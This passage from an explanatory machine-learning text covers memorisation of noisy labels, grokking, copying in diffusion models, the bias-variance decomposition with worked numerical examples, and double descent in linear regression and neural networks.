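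They also report the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but their numbers do not support it. With 5% of the labels wrong, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after a single update. A network unaffected by the wrong labels would match about as many of them by chance. It would misclassify 97.14% of the mislabelled images, and if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, one in nine of those answers would match the wrong label, which is 10.8% of the mislabelled images. After the next update, the network matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the wrong labels.

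The arithmetic result is more solid, but at that stage the networks had not learned the rule for addition, so they were memorising the correct labels as well as the incorrect ones. The result therefore does not show a network fitting noise before a pattern it could already detect.

### What remains inside a memorising network

When held-out accuracy falls late in training, the network may have lost what it learned, or it may still hold that information but no longer use it. Researchers distinguish these cases with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the outputs of one layer.

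If all labels are random and nothing else guides training, little structure survives. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with random labels. They classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. Accuracy was 40.6% with the untrained network's features and 12.4% after training, so memorisation had destroyed useful features that were present by chance. The damage was greatest in the later layers.

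The result changed when Anagnostidis and colleagues trained the network on altered copies of the images, with random crops, colour changes, reflections and blends of two images. The network again fitted all the random labels, but the probe now scored 76.2%, not far below the 83.6% of a network trained on true labels without altered copies. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. Their explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to store so many altered copies individually, so it has to learn features that stay the same when an image is cropped or recoloured. The last layers can then attach one label to each original image. Because the labels were random, the useful structure came from the choice of alterations.

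Labels can contain structure even when most of them are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave 80% of the training examples a random label, which was sometimes correct by chance. With ten classes, 28% of the images labelled "3" are still threes, while each other digit makes up only 8%. A method that averages over all images with the same label can therefore find the true class.

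For each label, the probe finds the main directions in which a layer's outputs vary, and it assigns a new image to the label whose directions fit best. It uses the same corrupted labels as the network. On MNIST with 80% corruption, the network scored 34% on correctly labelled test images, while the probe on its later layers scored over 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the network scored 25% and the probe scored about 75% on its best layer. The probe beat the network in every partly corrupted setting except ResNet-18 with 20% corruption.

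Early stopping would have done at least as well on MNIST, where the best network during training stayed above 90% accuracy even at 80% corruption. The probe is useful mainly as evidence that much of what the network had learned earlier survived later training.

In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probe's accuracy during training. It usually rose with the network's accuracy and peaked at about the same time. The network's accuracy then dropped steeply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers fell less and levelled off. They then built a simpler probe with one vector per class and replaced the weights of the network's final layer with these vectors. In most cases this improved test accuracy without further training. Much of the damage in the networks that improved was therefore in the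 final layer, which turns the network's features into an answer.

ResNet-18 was again an exception. Replacing its final weights often made it worse, and the best probe results came from its early layers. At high corruption, some of those results were better than the network's best accuracy at any point in training, but the probe had already done as well before training began. The results are evidence of a good probe on a rich set of random features, and we can infer little from them about what the network learned.

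Structure is easier to see in the arithmetic experiments, because the rule has a known form. In an exact solution for a similar network, the weights from the input numbers to a hidden unit follow a cosine wave as the number runs from 0 to 112. The unit's output weights follow a wave of the same frequency, whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit of their trained networks. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered almost every test problem correctly. The removed part on its own mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

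The filter alone does not account for the rule. It imposes a single frequency on each unit, and it also improved networks trained on clean labels, but it does not set the phases. The phases of the remaining waves still approximately satisfied the addition rule, so training must have produced that relation.

Separating the rule from the noise was much harder without knowing about the waves. Liu and Lu ranked whole hidden units by the largest contribution each could make to an answer and kept the highest-ranked ones, but this recovered far less accuracy than the filter. The rule and the memorised labels were spread over many of the same units. In a small transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies of the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

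### Grokking: memorising first

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described networks that memorise a training set long before they learn its rule. They trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97, with every number presented as an unrelated symbol. The network answered almost all training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving new ones until 100,000 steps and reached near-perfect validation accuracy only at about a million. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so stopping when it began to rise would have made the network seem unable to learn division.

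The linearised model explains why the network did not learn the rule first. Before training, a network that receives numbers as unrelated symbols treats two problems as similar only if they share a number, as 5 + 2 and 5 + 3 do. In modular addition, such problems never have the same answer. No direction with a large eigenvalue matches the rule, so correct labels are as hard to fit as arbitrary ones. A network therefore learns structure before noise only if its initial measure of similarity already reflects that structure.

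It is less clear why the network finds the rule later. One account is that the features, and H with them, change slowly during training until problems with the same answer have similar features. The linearised model, in which H is fixed, then no longer describes the network well. Changing features cannot be the only cause of grokking, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also observed it in linear regression, where the features never change. They induced it by adding irrelevant inputs, and they suggest that it may occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity.

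Another account of grokking concerns the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss was low whenever the weights were large enough, giving an L-shaped curve, but test loss was low only at intermediate sizes, giving a U-shaped one. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training set and still do badly on new problems until its weights shrink. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

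Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, and it becomes the main influence on them once the training loss is close to zero and the gradient is tiny. At the usual settings of Power and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, weight decay alone would multiply the weights by 0.999 at each step and halve them in about 700 steps. At a tenth of that strength, halving them would take about 7,000 steps. A rule needs the same weights however many problems it covers, while stored answers need more weight for every additional problem. Steady shrinking therefore favours the rule, provided that the network can find it.

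The experiments only partly support this explanation. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. Late generalisation also occurred in the noisy arithmetic experiments, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner with two optimisers but not clearly with a third. Yet the million-step run used no weight decay, so grokking does not require it. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, though less. Power and colleagues conclude that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

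In grokking, the delay between fitting the training set and learning the rule depends strongly on the amount of data. In one task, with about 25% to 30% of all problems in the training set, removing another percentage point made the median time to learn the rule 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. Grokking is therefore a small-data effect, but it offers little reason to train for longer on an ordinary small dataset. The tasks in the original study had exact rules and no wrong labels, yet the networks never learned some of the operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with up to 95% of all problems in the training set. While validation accuracy is flat, it doesn't show whether the network will eventually learn the rule.

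### When image generators start to copy

Diffusion models, which generate images, usually learn general structure first. Training adds varying amounts of random noise to each image, and the network learns to estimate the original. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A network that minimised the training loss perfectly could produce only its training images, so a diffusion model can generate new images only if it doesn't fit its training data completely.

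The size of the training set strongly affects how often a model copies its training images. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Copies made up 92.2% of the small-data model's images and none of the large-data model's. The copying arose at medium noise levels. When they used the large-data model for those steps alone, the small-data model stopped copying, and the reverse exchange raised the large-data model's copying rate to 92.2%.

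Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks with four million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 updates per training image, which is roughly 300,000 updates for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the model generates good new faces. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its image quality peaked.

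Repetition alone does not explain why copying starts later on larger datasets. With batches of 512, copying begins after the network has trained on each image about 154,000 times, regardless of how many images there are. But Bonnaire and colleagues also trained networks on the full dataset at every update, so that each update used every image once. The number of repetitions before copying began then grew in proportion to the number of images.

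They also found that test loss starts to rise some time before the first copies appear, so the rise gives advance warning. Wider networks began producing both good images and copies sooner, by the same factor. If the training set is large enough for the network, copying never begins, because no setting of the weights can reproduce so many images.

The eigenvalue account explains the growing gap. The network is trained on n images, each under m samples of noise. Urfin and colleagues showed that the eigenvalues of the matrix that plays the role of H fall into two groups. The large ones correspond to general features of the images and grow in proportion to nm/d, where d is the number of pixels. The small ones correspond to details of the noise around individual images and grow only with m. In their setting, the time to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to nm/(dλ). For the large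 eigenvalues, n, m and d cancel, so the time is constant. For the small ones, the time is proportional to n/d, so it doubles when the number of images doubles.

The derivation assumes the linearised model and a fixed level of noise. Real face images matched the theory only partly. The eigenvalues still formed two groups, but the group of large eigenvalues had about as many members as there were images, whereas the theory predicted one for each pixel. The two groups also persisted in an ordinary network whose features changed during training.

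Urfin and colleagues then tested whether the small eigenvalues cause the copying. In the linearised model, they discarded all but the largest eigenvalues and added the rest back step by step. The number needed for copying to start grew in proportion to the number of training images, while the number needed for realistic faces hardly changed. In the ordinary network, trained on 256 faces, they added a penalty just strong enough to hold back the directions with small eigenvalues. After 10,000 steps, about half of the images generated without the penalty were copies, compared with none of those generated with it, and the penalty did not worsen the test loss.

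## What does the bias-variance decomposition say about networks?

The bias-variance decomposition splits a model's expected squared error into three parts: noise in the labels, a systematic tendency towards the wrong answer (bias), and sensitivity to the particular training set (variance). It is an identity, so it holds for every model. The bias-variance trade-off is a separate claim that larger models have less bias but more variance. This claim often fails as networks get wider, because bias usually falls while variance rises at first and then falls.

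### Deriving the decomposition

Suppose that the label at input x is y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average label and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s. A model trained on one random training set predicts h(x). Let h̄(x) be the average of h(x) over all possible training sets of the same size. The error on a new example is then

y − h = (y − f) + (f − h̄) + (h̄ − h).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because y − f and h̄ − h have mean zero, f − h̄ is a fixed number, and the noise in a new label is independent of the training set. This leaves

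E[(y − h)²] = s + (f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²],

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. For squared error the noise s is the Bayes risk, so squared bias and variance together make up the expected excess risk.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) stresses that the decomposition does not prove a trade-off between bias and variance. The derivation does not involve the size of the model. Lower bias would have to mean higher variance only if the total error stayed constant, and it does not have to. For instance, adding a random number with mean zero to every prediction would raise the variance without changing the bias.

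### A line and a quadratic

Three noisy labels at x = 0, 1 and 2 are enough to show a real trade-off. Call the labels y₀, y₁ and y₂. The least-squares line through them predicts

y₀/12 + y₁/3 + 7y₂/12

at x = 1.5, while the quadratic through all three points predicts

−y₀/8 + 3y₁/4 + 3y₂/8.

Each label has noise variance s, so the variance of a prediction is s times the sum of the squares of the labels' coefficients. This variance is 0.458s for the line and 0.719s for the quadratic.

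If the true function is x², the average labels are 0, 1 and 4. The quadratic then predicts 2.25 on average, which is correct. The line predicts 2.667 on average, so its bias is 0.417 and its squared bias is 0.174. The line has the lower excess risk when 0.174 + 0.458s is less than 0.719s, that is, when s exceeds 2/3. With s = 1, the line's excess risk is 0.632 and the quadratic's is 0.719. With s = 0.25, the quadratic's is lower, at 0.180 against 0.288.

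The quadratic interpolates the labels and has the same form as the truth, but with enough noise the line predicts better despite having the wrong form. Errors are much larger further from the data. At x = 3 the variance is 2.33s for the line and 19s for the quadratic, where s is the noise variance, and the line's squared bias is 11.1. The line still predicts better only when s is above 2/3.

### The original network experiments

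*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) made the trade-off standard advice for networks. It states that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Geman and colleagues expected variance to grow with the number of hidden units, and tested this on networks with one hidden layer.

In an artificial task, Geman and colleagues trained each network on 100 examples to classify points as above or below a sine curve. When the labels followed the curve exactly, the largest network, with 15 hidden units, had the lowest error. When they made labels near the curve ambiguous, a network with one hidden unit did best.

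Geman and colleagues also used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people and flipped each black or white pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder. Each training set had 200 digits, and most network sizes got 50 training sets. Two older methods, which average the labels of nearby examples, showed a clear trade-off, but the networks did not, because variance dipped in the largest ones, with up to 24 hidden units. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and early stopping, and kept their claim.

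Neal argues that the network results never supported the claim that variance rises with network size. Variance fell over roughly the upper two-thirds of the range of sizes in the digit experiment, and between about 7 and 15 hidden units in the exact version of the sine task. Of the three network experiments, only the ambiguous sine task fits the claim. Variance may have fallen on the digits because most of the networks were overparameterised. A network with only eight hidden units already has 2,146 weights, more than the 2,000 target values in a training set (ten for each digit image), although early stopping makes this comparison uncertain.

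Geman and colleagues found a trade-off over training time. In a network with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose as training continued, and total error was lowest after about 100 steps. The early-stopping formula in the last section describes the same trade-off, where the unfitted signal is the squared bias and the fitted noise is the variance.

### Variance in wider networks

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with much wider networks, again with one hidden layer. They trained 50 networks of each width, each on a different bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random from the original training set with repeats allowed. They calculated the variance from the spread of the predictions, and the squared bias from the distance between the average prediction and the labels. This treats any label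 noise as bias, because the true average label is unknown. Both bias and variance fell as width increased on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

The result also held for networks trained on only 100 MNIST examples for 10,000 epochs, but it depended on choosing a separate learning rate for each width using validation data. When every network used a rate of 0.01, variance followed a U-shape as width increased, and bias did not fall steadily. Neal and colleagues consider separate tuning the fairer comparison because one rate can suit some widths and not others. Someone with only 100 labelled examples in total would have to set some aside for validation, leaving fewer for training.

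Bootstrapping adds uncertainty at this size. A bootstrap set drawn from 100 images contains only about 63 different ones, and two such sets share about 40, so the measured variance may differ from the variance across entirely new sets of 100 images.

Linear regression partly explains why variance need not keep rising. With N parameters and m examples, the average variance at the training inputs is (N/m)s when N is at most m. This gives 2s/3 for the line above and s for the quadratic. Neal and colleagues show that once N exceeds m, the average becomes (r/m)s, where r is the number of independent directions in the training inputs and cannot exceed m. Extra parameters then add no variance at the training inputs. The formula does not limit the variance at other inputs, as the value of 19s at x = 3 shows.

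### Why averaging networks removes only part of the variance

Two networks trained on the same examples can still differ, because they start from different random weights or receive the examples in a different order. Neal and colleagues separate this effect from that of the training set with the law of total variance:

Var(h) = E_S[Var_O(h | S)] + Var_S(E_O[h | S]).

Here S is the training set and O is the random choices made during training. The optimisation variance, E_S[Var_O(h | S)], is the variance in predictions among networks trained on the same data, averaged over training sets. The sampling variance, Var_S(E_O[h | S]), is the variance that remains after averaging the predictions of infinitely many networks trained on each set.

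An ensemble of M networks trained on the same data therefore has a variance of

sampling variance + (optimisation variance)/M.

If the sampling variance is 0.03 and the optimisation variance is 0.02, one network has a variance of 0.05 and an ensemble of ten has a variance of 0.032. Adding more networks cannot reduce the variance below 0.03, because they are all trained on the same sample and its random variation affects them all. Averaging predictions also leaves the bias unchanged.

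Neal and colleagues measured the variance due to the random seed (optimisation variance) and the variance due to the choice of training set (sampling variance). They trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten training sets. Optimisation variance fell with width once the networks were overparameterised, while sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Averaging very wide networks of this kind that differ only in their seed therefore reduces variance very little.

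This limits what disagreement between networks can reveal. The networks that Attri and Guth compared differed only in their starting weights, so their disagreement reflected optimisation variance alone. If every network learned the same chance pattern from the training set, they would make the same errors without disagreeing.

*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a way to make training exactly repeatable and reports how much scores vary. Changing the order of the training examples gave a standard deviation of 0.005 over 20 runs, while changing which part of the data the network learned from gave 0.012. The 0.012 comes from only three splits of the data, and it rose to 0.031 under a different rule for ordering the examples, so the two sources of variation are not independent. Exact repeatability removes optimisation variance only by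 making the same random choice every time, and that choice may be an unlucky one.

These figures also describe the spread of an overall score, which can hide variance in the predictions. Two models that are each 90% accurate have the same score, but if they make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree on 20% of all patients.

### Variance that rises and then falls

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a pattern that accounts for both the old results and the new ones. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs into two random halves and trained a network on each. If the two networks give outputs h₁ and h₂ for a test image, the estimated variance is

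(h₁ − h₂)²/2.

The squared difference is divided by two because the difference between two independent predictions has twice the variance of one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 give a variance estimate of 0.08. Subtracting the variance from the total error gives the squared bias, which again includes any label noise. This was repeated for three random splits. The two halves share no examples, which avoids the overlap between bootstrap sets, but the result describes networks trained on half the data. With 200 labelled examples, the method would measure the variance of training on 100.

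The networks were versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, with widths from an eighth of the standard to four times it. Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Because bias was much larger than variance, total error fell throughout. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures and datasets, and with training sets of only 2,500 photographs, where both bias and variance were higher. They also point out that variance rises and then falls in the earlier graphs of Neal and colleagues, who had emphasised the fall. When Yang and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, variance grew enough to create a peak in total error as well.

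A simplified network that they analysed shows how variance can rise and fall. Its first layer has fixed random weights, only its second layer is trained, and it has no nonlinear steps. The training data has no label noise and far more examples than input dimensions. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions. With almost no weight decay and γ up to 1, their formulas give a squared bias of (1 − γ)² and a variance of γ(1 − γ), in units where the true outputs have variance 1.

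| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer keeps only a random fraction γ of the input directions. When γ is small, all networks predict values close to zero, so their predictions are wrong but vary little. Variance is highest at intermediate γ, where each network keeps a different set of directions, and it falls again as γ approaches 1, where all networks predict correctly. Because the model assumes unlimited data, all of this variance comes from the random first layer. Averaging a large ensemble would remove it, halving the error at γ = 0.5. The model explains one source of the rise and fall in variance but cannot describe sampling variance, which matters most on small datasets.

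### Classification losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Yang and colleagues used a version of the decomposition for this loss. It replaces the ordinary average prediction with a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of each label's probability over networks, converting the results back into probabilities and scaling them to sum to 1. Squared bias becomes the loss of this mean prediction, and variance becomes the average extra loss of the individual networks.

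Suppose there are two labels, and two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct one. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with an average of 0.399. The geometric mean of the two networks' probabilities is 0.671 for the correct label and 0.224 for the other, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to sum to 1. The bias term is therefore −ln 0.75 = 0.288, and the remaining 0.112 of the average loss is variance.

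With 10,000 training examples, Yang and colleagues again found that bias fell and variance peaked. Their estimates for cross-entropy somewhat overstate bias and understate variance, but the shapes of the curves stayed the same as they added more splits. A thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), reports similar measurements for two other families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Variance peaked at a width slightly below the one needed for interpolation.

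The error rate has no equally simple decomposition, and variance can reduce it. If a network's most common answer for an image is wrong, but it classifies the image correctly after training on 40% of possible training sets, its expected error on that image is 60%. Without variance, it would always give the wrong answer, and the error would be 100%. However, Neal and colleagues proved that the error rate is at most four times the expected squared error, so a squared error of 0.02 guarantees an error rate of at most 8%.

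Recent work on language models uses "bias" and "variance" in a different sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the cross-entropy version of the decomposition to a single trained model, whose answers vary with the examples in the prompt and with random sampling. Its main measure is the share of error that counts as variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that this measure is flawed when each answer is a single choice rather than a set of probabilities. The geometric mean then puts almost all its probability on the most common answer, so if that answer is correct, nearly all the error counts as variance. A model that is right 99 times in 100 scores close to 1, but so does one that is right 40 times in 100, provided each wrong answer is less common than the right one. Neither study measured variance by retraining its models on new samples, so these figures don't show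 whether a model overfits.

### Deeper networks

Adding layers has a different effect from adding width. Yang and colleagues compared versions of ResNet with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that the deeper ones had lower bias but higher variance. Variance rose by only about 0.01, which was less than the drop in bias, so total error usually fell.

Neal and colleagues also found that variance rises with depth. In plain networks the rise was roughly linear, and bias did not fall steadily, because very deep plain networks are hard to train. They then chose starting weights that keep signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. With these weights, bias fell with depth, variance rose slowly, and going from 25 to 200 layers raised test error by only about 0.1%. Depth therefore involves a trade-off, but a mild one when training works well.

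Extra depth may not lower the bias on small datasets. In simulations with 700 examples and networks of three to six layers, *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) found that deeper networks tended to have more bias. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution about depth when data are few. It balances the error from the limits of the architecture, which falls with depth, against an upper bound on variance, which may grow with depth. Where the bound grows, the depth with the best guarantee increases with the number of examples. The actual variance may be lower than the bound, so a network of that depth may not predict best.

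### Fixed and random training inputs

Bias and variance also depend on what changes from one training set to the next. For the line and the quadratic, the inputs stayed at 0, 1 and 2 and only the noise changed, which statisticians call a fixed design. In a random design, which Neal, Yang and their colleagues used, the inputs change too.

Suppose the true function is x², there is no noise, and half of all training sets have inputs 0, 1 and 2 while the other half have −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. At x = 1.5, where the true value is 2.25, a fitted straight line predicts 2.667 with the first set of inputs and 1.917 with the second. If the inputs are held fixed, the prediction can't vary, so the variance is zero and the squared bias, averaged over the two sets, is 0.14. If the inputs are random, the average prediction is 2.29, so the squared bias is below 0.002 and almost all of the same 0.14 average squared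 error is variance.

Keeping the training inputs fixed, rather than drawing them at random each time, can therefore only increase the average squared bias and reduce the variance. This helps to reconcile the steadily falling bias that Yang and colleagues found with theoretical studies in which bias also peaks, because those studies kept the inputs fixed. Yang and colleagues state the effect of fixing the inputs correctly in one passage but reverse it in another.

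Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, uses "fixed design" in a stricter sense, in which test examples have the same inputs as the training examples but new noisy labels. She argues that the textbook trade-off comes largely from this setting and can fail on new inputs even for methods as simple as nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k closest training examples. The variance of this method is s/k, which is largest at k = 1, where the model is most flexible.

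A nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1 has no bias at a training input, because the closest example is the input itself, but it can be biased at a new input, which has no exact match. Suppose the truth is f(x) = x and the training inputs are 0 and 1. At x = 0.4, k = 1 predicts 0 on average and k = 2 predicts 0.5, so moving from k = 1 to k = 2 cuts the squared bias from 0.16 to 0.01. It also halves the variance. In Curth's simulation with 100 training examples and five input features, increasing k to about 10 also reduced both bias and variance on new inputs.

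At the training inputs, by contrast, all interpolating models have the same expected squared error of 2s. Half of it comes from the noise in the new label and half from the noise in the old label, which the model reproduces exactly. Making a network wider than it needs to be to interpolate can therefore reduce error only at other inputs.

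## Why can test error rise and then fall as a model grows?

Test error can peak near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which fitting every training label exactly first becomes possible. A model of that size can fit the labels in very few ways, and fitting the noise in them takes large weights. A larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one with smaller weights, so the error falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this pattern double descent. Linear regression also produces it and shows how it works.

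### Least squares with more and more features

Suppose there are n training examples with p features each, and the features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call such inputs isotropic, because they vary equally in every direction. Each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to r², the strength of the signal.

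A linear predictor with p weights, all starting at zero, is trained on n examples by gradient descent on the squared error. If p is smaller than n, it converges to the ordinary least-squares fit. If p is larger than n, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give formulas for the error on new inputs. They hold in the limit where n and p are large and the ratio g = p/n stays fixed. The variance is

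σ²g/(1 − g) if g < 1, and σ²/(g − 1) if g > 1.

For fixed training inputs, the squared bias is zero below the threshold and r²(1 − 1/g) above it. The table shows the formulas' values for 100 training examples.

| Features p | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk if r² = 5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1σ² | 0 | 1σ² |
| 90 | 9σ² | 0 | 9σ² |
| 110 | 10σ² | 0.09r² | 10.5σ² |
| 200 | 1σ² | 0.5r² | 3.5σ² |
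| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.9r² | 4.6σ² |

At p = 100 the formulas give an infinite variance, but only at new inputs. When p = 90, the last section's formula gives an average variance at the training inputs of 0.9σ², a tenth of the table's value for new inputs.

The bias grows above the threshold because 100 examples contain information about only 100 directions. Gradient descent leaves the weights at zero in all other directions, so a model with 1,000 features misses about 90% of the signal.

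The largest model in the table has an excess risk of 4.6σ², barely better than the 5σ² from always predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that the best p is always below the threshold if the inputs are isotropic and the model includes every relevant feature. Very large models can have lower error than smaller ones if the smaller ones leave out a relevant feature. An omitted feature that is independent of the others acts like extra label noise, so test error can peak even when every label is correct. Large models can also do better if each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying variables, because every new feature then adds information about them. In that case, Hastie and colleagues found that the error can keep falling as p grows without limit, which is closer to what happens in neural networks.

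### How small eigenvalues magnify noise

For a linear predictor, the matrix H from the earlier sections contains the dot products of the training inputs. If its nonzero eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the variance for isotropic inputs is

σ²(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + …).

An eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore adds 100σ² on its own.

Two training examples show how fitting noise can cause a large test error. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and the true weights are 1 and 0, both labels should be 1. If noise raises the second label to 1.2, the only exact fit has weights 1 and 2, because the second weight must turn an input difference of 0.1 into an output difference of 0.2. The prediction for a new input (1, 1) is then 3 instead of 1. The smaller eigenvalue of H = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the two training inputs, is about 0.005.

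If we add an irrelevant third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the smallest weights that fit both examples exactly become about 1, 0.02 and 0.2, and the smaller eigenvalue becomes 0.38. The predictor still fits the noisy label, but without a large weight, because the extra feature makes the two examples easier to tell apart.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why tiny eigenvalues appear near the threshold. With 100 features, on average half of a new example's squared length lies outside the directions covered by the first 50 examples, but only a hundredth lies outside those covered by the first 99. The 100th example is then almost a combination of the earlier ones, but it has its own noisy label, which the predictor can fit only by putting a large weight on the small part that lies outside. Once there are many more examples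 than features, the predictor cannot fit every label, and the noise largely averages out.

Belkin and colleagues illustrated the second descent by fitting ten points with a network whose first layer was random and fixed. The overall size of the trained weights, scaled for the number of units, was about 695 with 40 hidden units and about 159 with 4,000, and the larger network's fitted curve was visibly smoother. The improvement depends on a training method that tends to produce small weights. A method that produced an arbitrary exact fit might gain nothing from the extra units.

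Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the eigenvalue explanation to ordinary networks. They derive a lower bound on the expected loss that grows as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian shrinks. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so its eigenvalues measure curvature. The derivation approximates the effect of adding one training example and covers only networks with a single output, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that there is still no complete theory of double descent in deep nonlinear networks.

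### When more data makes predictions worse

The peak depends on the ratio of features to examples, so adding examples can also move a fixed model towards the peak. With p = 100 features, raising n from 50 to 90 examples increases the variance from σ² to 9σ² and reduces the squared bias from 0.5r² to 0.1r². The extra 40 examples therefore increase the excess risk whenever r² is less than 20σ². If r² = 5σ², the excess risk rises from 3.5σ² to 9.5σ², and it does not fall back to 3.5σ² until n reaches about 129.

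Nakkiran simulated this with 1,000 features and a much stronger signal, r² = 100σ². Under his formulas, excess risk below the threshold is lowest at 900 examples, where it is 0.19r². With 990 examples it rises to about r², no better than always predicting zero. Averages over 50 simulated training sets closely matched the theory.

Deep networks trained on a few hundred examples usually have far more weights than they need to fit the data, so they are well past this peak. Training only a linear output layer on features from an existing network is riskier. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, so an unpenalised least-squares fit to about 500 labelled examples would be close to the threshold, and going from 250 examples to 500 could increase test error. Real features are correlated, so the formulas give only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

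### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Belkin and colleagues increased the size of several kinds of model. In one experiment, they trained networks with a random, fixed first layer on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of hidden units. Test error peaked at 10,000 units, where the network did no better than guessing. With more units, it fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak.

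They also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer, on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units, which matches the 40,000 target values in the training set (ten for each digit). Networks below this size started from the trained weights of a smaller network, while larger ones started from random weights. Starting every network from random weights made the results noisier, but the peak was still visible.

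In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) moved to modern architectures. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of transformers on translation. They also varied training time, the number of examples and the share of training labels they replaced with wrong ones.

Without added label noise, the ResNets' test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off near the threshold and then fell again. Adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, test error peaked even without added noise. More training examples, more label noise and altered copies of the images all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger models. Some transformers of intermediate size translated worse after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000, because this shift outweighed the benefit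 of extra data.

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises it, so one network can pass through the threshold as it trains. They proposed that greater complexity helps when it is well below or well above the number of examples, but may hurt when the two are close. The proposal is hard to refute, because they could not say how wide the harmful range is or how small the training error has to be. (They used 10% as a rule of thumb.)

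### Error that rises and falls during training

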